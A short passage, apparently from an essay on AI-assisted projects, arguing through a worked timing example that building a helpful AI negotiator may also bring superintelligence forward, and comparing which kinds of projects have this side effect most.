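Finally, work on a helpful AI tool may speed up AI in general. Suppose a project delivers an AI negotiator 12 months sooner, but its methods also bring superintelligence forward by two months. The negotiator then arrives ten months earlier relative to superintelligence, but everyone has two months less for work that AI can't speed up, such as building factories and negotiating treaties. If superintelligence also came 12 months sooner, the negotiator would arrive no earlier relative to it, and everyone would have a year less for that work.

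Projects that collect data, test existing tools or help officials use them probably have less of this effect than projects that make models better at reasoning, and installing air filters has almost none.
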